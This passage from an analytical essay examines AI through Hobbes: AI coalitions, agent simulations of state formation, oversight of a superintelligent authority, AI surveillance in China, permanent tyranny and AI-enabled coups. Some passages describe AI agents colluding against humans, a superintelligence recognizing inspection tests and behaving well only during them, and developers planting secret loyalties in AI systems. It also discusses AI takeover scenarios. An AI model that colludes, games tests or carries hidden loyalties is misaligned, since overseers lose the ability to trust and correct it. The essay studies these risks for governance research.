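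He takes the mechanism from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who called it a "reverse dominance hierarchy". Among capuchin monkeys the strongest male rules, but weaker humans can use weapons and coalitions to bring down a bully. This is nearly the opposite of Hobbes's solution, because the group's members prevent anyone from becoming sovereign. Hobbes argues in chapter 17 that a multitude whose members each follow their own judgment can't defend itself.

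The coalition works only if no AI is stronger than all the others combined, and Hendrycks warns that power is often very concentrated. The degree of concentration matters greatly. If the second-strongest AI is half as strong as the first, the third a third as strong, and so on, then the second, third and fourth together are stronger than the first. If the second is instead a quarter as strong as the first, the third a ninth as strong, and so on, then the others combined never exceed about 65 per cent of the first's strength, however many join.

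The AIs might also collude against humans. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) cites research in which language-model agents in competitive markets colluded and divided the market among themselves without explicit instructions to do so. To prevent collusion, Hendrycks would make AIs depend on people, but he concedes that humans have little to offer advanced AIs and that AIs may evolve ways around any artificial dependence. The coalition also replaces the risk of one bad agent with the risk that the whole system fails. Hendrycks still finds it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be safer than a single powerful AI.

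*AgentCity* (2026) proposes to govern AI agents without a ruler, through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. It calls this "the sword without the sovereign". But people can still overrule the code, and in Hobbes's terms whoever can do that is the sovereign. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts on Ethereum, to take tens of millions of dollars. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted a revised ledger that reversed the theft.

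### A simulated commonwealth

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang et al., 2024) tested whether AI agents would leave the state of nature in the way Hobbes described. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, made the decisions for nine agents in a simple world. Each agent began with two units of food and ten of land, ate one unit of food a day, and could farm, trade, rob or donate. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate and was supposed to receive protection in return.

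In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs with varied settings, robberies fell from 39.1 per cent of actions before a ruler emerged to 3.7 per cent afterwards. Farming rose from 47.7 to 73.7 per cent and trade offers from 13.2 to 22.8 per cent. But the share of offers that agents accepted fell slightly, from about a third.

The rules produce much of this result. Nobody can leave a superior, and when a superior concedes to someone stronger, all its subordinates go with it. Eight concessions by independent agents are therefore enough to put all nine agents under one ruler, and nothing can undo them. The prompts also instruct subordinates always to accept their superior's actions and never to act against it, which partly explains the fall in resisted robberies from 31.2 to 1.0 per cent. Dai and colleagues designed the prompts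 so that the model's most likely answers would be the most rational ones. When they restricted the model to those answers, the agents robbed and resisted more, and a ruler emerged later or not at all, although Hobbes expected reason to lead people toward peace.

Even without these rules, the agents would be weak evidence for Hobbes. The prompts describe motives taken from his psychology, such as glory and distrust of strangers, and the model's training text very probably included many summaries of *Leviathan*, so it may just be continuing a familiar story. Suppose the agents would form a commonwealth 90 per cent of the time if Hobbes were right about people, and 80 per cent of the time if he were wrong. Seeing them form one should raise a 50 per cent confidence in Hobbes to only 53 per cent.

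Later work interprets the experiment differently. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, takes it as a sign that agents can "spontaneously establish institutions", but this overlooks how much the rules determine the outcome. *The Energy Society* (2026) concludes more modestly that a simple log of past actions gives agents enough memory for rich social behaviour. *MASS* (2026) reports a separate simulation of how states form, in which agents spent about 23 per cent of their resources on conflict under anarchy and less than 10 per cent once governance emerged. It treats this as support for the theory that conflict creates states, but the problem of training data applies here too. Lee and colleagues argue that no true society of AI agents exists yet. One of their requirements is a large population, and nine agents are too few.

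### A ruler without equals

Hobbes's subjects are roughly equal, and his sovereign is as mortal as they are. A superintelligence that could copy itself and run its own machines might have nothing to fear from people, so it might not need an agreement with them for its own safety.

In chapter 31 of Leviathan, Hobbes writes that a being with irresistible power, by which he means God, would rule everyone by right of that power alone, without any covenant. An AI Leviathan too strong to be challenged therefore falls outside his theory of the state, which rests on covenant.

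Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled can roughly understand one another. He imagines a superintelligent authority with a limited constitutional mandate, such as monitoring existential risks or checking compliance with a treaty. This authority at least tries to do its job, human institutions can override it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. He then applies six tests, treating each as necessary.

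| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see, question and punish what it does? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power to interfere? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
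| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Fails, but better design might help |

Accountability requires overseers whose minds are comparable to those they oversee. Legislators may find a central bank's reasoning hard to follow, for example, but they can still check the inflation figures, question its governor and appoint a new one. If one check is weak, the others still work, but all of them require overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost argues that the checks would fail together if an AI were far more capable than its overseers.

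Rost's verdict on legitimacy depends on the difference between reasoning that is hidden and reasoning that nobody could follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a secret formula for predicting reoffending, but not to let it determine a sentence. The company behind COMPAS could have published the formula, and people would have understood it. Humans might be unable to follow some of a superintelligence's reasoning even with full access to it. Rost accepts that legitimacy would no longer be a structural failure if better research tools made that reasoning understandable. He also admits that the joint collapse of the checks on accountability is partly structural, so the count of four is less firm than the table suggests.

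### Would a narrow mandate be enough?

People can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. An AI that only looked for banned AI projects could tell human inspectors where one was and what evidence to look for, and they could confirm it without following the AI's reasoning. Rost already assumes a limited mandate, and suggests further restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge the results. He also suggests having several AIs check one another, though that would bring back Hendrycks's problem of collusion.

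Inspection would expose false accusations but not violations that the AI failed to report. Inspectors could secretly set up fake violations to test the AI. If it caught all 300 realistic fakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that it missed no more than about 1 per cent of such violations. But a superintelligence might recognize the tests and behave well only during them.

Keeping the mandate narrow is also hard. Rost expects legislatures to hand over more tasks if the AI performs well, and a crisis could justify action beyond its powers. The mandate's boundaries are vague, so a ban on advanced AI could grow to cover chips, then research, then personal computers. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, which would help if people could still enforce the expiry date. Rome limited its dictators to six months.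 Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days, but other Romans could have punished him if he had stayed.

Human control may also weaken enforcement, as Convergence Analysis points out, because anyone who can switch off the enforcer can be bribed or threatened into doing so. If each of five guardians independently has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupted, and any one can switch off the AI, the chance that a corrupt guardian can do so is 23 per cent. Requiring three of the five to act together reduces this to about 0.1 per cent. But the same rule makes it harder to stop an AI that goes wrong. If each guardian has an even chance of noticing the fault, the chance that enough notice to stop the AI falls from 97 to 50 per cent. If Rost is right, the guardians would also tend to miss the same faults, and adding more guardians would help less than these figures imply.

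Existing arrangements are far weaker than any of these proposals. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so in Hobbes's terms it is a covenant without a sword. The European Commission can enforce its rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and, according to The Next Web, fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, it cannot stop a company from developing AI elsewhere.

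## AI surveillance states and the danger of permanent tyranny

No AI-equipped world authority exists, so there is no direct evidence of how one would treat its subjects. But national governments already use AI to watch people, and the most detailed evidence on whether this helps them keep control comes from China.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about three million government contracts, including about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. They tracked each prefecture (the level of government below a province) by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events),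 police purchases rose the next quarter by about 0.7 of a contract (0.2 standard deviations). The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

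Testing whether the technology works is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The study therefore examined how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest. The increase was about a quarter smaller where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition. A similar difference in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced the increase by more than half, although cameras alone did little. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

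The one-quarter figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to about a half. The data also end in 2020, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. But they also found two effects that matter in the longer run. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Firms that won contracts after local unrest were producing about 49 per cent more software two years later, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Chinese spending on repression therefore helps to fund tools that other governments can buy.

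Governments can use language models to monitor text, much as they use facial recognition to monitor video. These models can often catch irony and allusion, which keyword filters tend to miss. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media. According to the users' own sales material, the tool sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. A month later TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples from a system that used a language model to flag politically sensitive content, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. It is unclear from these cases how well the tools worked.

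A world authority of the kind Bostrom describes would need surveillance to prevent catastrophes. Surveillance that reduces unrest by a quarter would be almost useless against people trying to release a pathogen, because the police might be able to miss only one attacker in 800,000. It could still be good enough to protect a tyrant, because a government can survive many small protests and only has to stop them from growing into something that could bring it down.

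### How tyrannies end

Past tyrannies have ended or become milder in several ways, and a regime would have to block all of them to make tyranny permanent. Permanent tyranny would be a form of lock-in, a state of affairs that cannot be changed for a very long time.

| What ended or softened the regime | Example | What could prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler's death | After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI that keeps pursuing the ruler's aims |
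| Soldiers who refuse orders | The Petrograd garrison joined the revolution of February 1917 | Automated soldiers and police |
| Revolt | Nicaraguan rebels defeated the Somoza regime's National Guard in 1979 | Surveillance that finds the organizers early, and overwhelming force |
| Foreign rivals | The Allies destroyed Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" after 12 years | A world government, which has no rivals |

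It is unclear how much the first of these matters. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

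Both could be right, because a regime that escapes one danger is still exposed to the others. Suppose each of the four dangers has a 1.25 per cent chance of ending a regime in any given year. The total risk is then 5 per cent a year, and the regime lasts 20 years on average. Eliminating one danger raises that average to about 27 years, and eliminating three raises it to 80. Only a regime that eliminates all four can last indefinitely. AI could help with the first three inside a single country, but foreign rivals would remain.

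Bostrom's 2005 paper on the singleton describes how rival states can act as a check on a state that adopts a ruinous economic system. The state may fall behind its competitors, or other states may invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and the example of a more successful society may inspire reform. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, though Bostrom suggests that a good one might preserve a variety of societies within itself as insurance. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), the legal scholar Ilya Somin emphasizes emigration, since people harmed by a world government would have nowhere to go.

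Emigration and the example of other countries can weaken a regime without a war. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admits these are guesses, but they are consistent only if he gave world government at most about a 20 per cent chance. Anyone who accepts his 25 per cent but thinks world government is more likely than not should put the overall risk above 12 per cent.

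### Preserving values and automating enforcement

Getting rid of rivals would not make a tyranny permanent if the regime's own aims changed over time, as they did in the Soviet Union. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could keep those aims from changing.

An AI could preserve the founders' values. Later readers of a constitution or a scripture have to guess what its writers would have thought about new questions, but an AI that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer those questions. Keeping several copies of the AI would protect it from random damage. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving a corrupted answer, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. If the copies were kept in many places, some would also survive a local disaster.

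The second step is to keep the institution acting on those values. AI systems could do all the work of officials and soldiers, who have their own aims. Experience might gradually change an AI's goals, so the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original or have other AIs watch for changes. As a last resort, it could forbid any philosophy or technology that might change how its AIs think. A country that did this would probably fall behind its rivals, but a world government could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals.

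Finally, the institution has to defend itself. If it started out dominant, it could build enough loyal AIs to far outnumber any opponents, and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or a rival institution.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain. They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This claim is only about feasibility, and it assumes that people learn how to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. The majority-vote calculation also holds only if errors are independent. If every copy misunderstood the founders in the same way, voting would not correct the mistake.

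The same methods could protect things most people value, such as basic rights or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that rival states could agree on a compromise and build an AI to enforce it. This would address Hobbes's problem that nobody can safely be the first to keep a promise. Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, who makes no covenant with his subjects, the enforcer would exist to carry out the agreement's terms. But if the terms proved bad, the parties might have no way to change them. An institution that could be changed only through approved procedures, such as democratic votes, would be safer than one that could not be changed at all.

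### A coup in one country

This process could begin without a world government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power in a single state. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist, but a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Developers could also give AI systems secret loyalties that would persist after the government or army adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan the takeover.

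The proposed remedies are meant to restore the need for cooperation. AI systems would refuse to help with a coup, independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the strongest systems. These measures would have to be in place before the army and the civil service came to depend on AI, because afterwards anyone who wanted to enforce them might have little power to do so.

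A successful plotter would still face other countries. If his country had only a small lead in AI, they could catch up, and the regime would remain exposed to competition and war. With a decisive lead, he might be able to stop them from catching up, which is one way Bostrom thinks a singleton could form. A coup in a leading AI power is therefore much more dangerous to the world than a coup elsewhere.

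### The narrow corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) are as worried about weak states as about strong ones. They develop the idea of the "narrow corridor" from Hammond's earlier essays. AI could push a country out of this corridor into either a "despotic Leviathan" that controls its people too closely or an "absent Leviathan" too weak to keep order or protect rights.

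AI would change the balance through three channels, the first of which is the discretion of individual officials. In 2022 Tesla recalled its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do. Police usually ignore this at an empty junction, but the software made every violation visible to the regulator. If AI watched people as closely, laws written with lenient enforcement in mind could become oppressive. But better AI could also make enforcement fairer. Bullock and colleagues note that automated US tax audits have fallen heavily on poorer people who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check.

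The second channel is the structure of government. As central software takes over decisions from officials who deal with the public, control may pass to the few people who run the software. Fewer people would also be able to refuse an improper order, much as in the coup scenario.

The third is democratic feedback. Bullock and colleagues imagine a "digital twin", an AI model of a citizen that could vote or comment on policy for them, and suggest that people might reasonably use one that represented them correctly 99 per cent of the time. Whether this is accurate enough depends on whether the errors favour one side. Among 10 million voters, random errors of 1 per cent would mostly cancel out and rarely change the result unless the vote was very close. If all the errors favoured the same side, they would switch 100,000 votes and change the margin by two percentage points. Whoever controlled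 the model could decide many elections this way while every citizen's twin still seemed to work well.

AI could also weaken the state. People could use it to invent identities, disguise payments and organize without the state's knowledge, and private organizations that adopted AI faster than governments might take over some government authority. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, such as systems that analyse data without decrypting it. They also recommend research into how AI systems reach decisions, human oversight of automated agencies, and small-scale trials of new institutions.

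These remedies seem most useful in a country that is already free. A government that wants more control can ban the privacy tools and appoint obedient overseers. The remedies can also conflict, since encryption that protects a dissident from a despotic state may protect a terrorist from a weak one. Bullock and colleagues would allow the authorities to breach privacy in narrowly defined circumstances, but this again depends on someone being able to hold the authorities to those limits.

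China left the corridor well before facial recognition, so AI was not the cause. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four models score twelve countries decade by decade, and their average places China on the despotic side after 1949. The models had probably been trained on plenty of writing about the theory they were applying, so their scores support it only weakly. Because China was already despotic, "AI-tocracy" is evidence that AI can strengthen an existing despotism, but not that it would turn a free country into one. A world government would also be hard to restrain, because the society that would have to restrain it is divided by language, religion and nationality and has little experience of acting together.

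### Does fear of catastrophe lead to tyranny?

Caplan warns in a 2008 Econlib post that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government that then turns totalitarian. He argues that governments have often done more harm by attacking a problem than the problem would have done if left alone.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, gave a religious version of this argument in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and the need for regulation. Douthat replied that such a ruler might be very glad to have Palantir's technology. Caplan's version is easier to assess because it does not require anyone to intend the tyranny.

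In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan criticizes the same kind of fear from a left-wing perspective, but he thinks it strengthens companies, not a world state. He argues that AI executives who warn of extinction present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians, which he says attracts investment, weakens democratic oversight, and draws attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. His argument doesn't settle how large the danger is, because an executive can profit from a warning that is true. One of his examples of governments focusing on future systems, Executive Order 14110, is out of date because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

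OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan attributes his return mainly to the leverage of Microsoft, OpenAI's dominant funder and cloud provider. A board or a treaty may therefore fail to control a powerful AI if those who fund and run the AI resist.

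The Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) is more hopeful. Its author, a classical liberal, considers the state a "tragic necessity" but thinks AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new kinds of civilization possible. This would weaken Hobbes's case for a sovereign, but people would still need protection from whoever controlled the AI.

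Defenders of stronger global governance can reply that rivalry is also dangerous, because it may end in a catastrophic war or in one state winning and imposing a singleton on everyone else. Bostrom suggests that a singleton formed before anyone gained such an advantage might share the benefits more fairly. His 2019 argument for building a careful system before a panic applies here too.

Caplan's figures imply that world government adds about 25 percentage points to the chance of a tyranny lasting a thousand years. Suppose such a tyranny would be just as bad as extinction, and that a world government would remove all risk of extinction. World government would then be worth having over a thousand years if the annual risk of extinction without it were more than about 1 in 3,500. Caplan thinks most of the risks people worry about are far smaller than that. Many people who work on AI safety think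 the risk is far larger, so they could disagree with him about world government even if they accepted his estimates for tyranny.

But a world government that only halved the annual risk would, at best, barely offset the danger of tyranny. Halving a constant annual risk, whatever its size, lowers the total risk over a thousand years by at most 25 percentage points. The case for accepting the danger of tyranny therefore depends heavily on the government being very good at preventing catastrophe, or on extinction being much worse than a tyranny that might eventually end.

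A last reply is that permanent rule through AI requires the AI to stay obedient. A dictator who replaced his soldiers with machines would rely on systems that nobody yet fully knows how to control, which may deter some people from trying. But this offers his subjects little comfort. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if people keep building more capable AI without learning to control it, the likely alternative to a locked-in human regime is rule by AIs with goals of their own.
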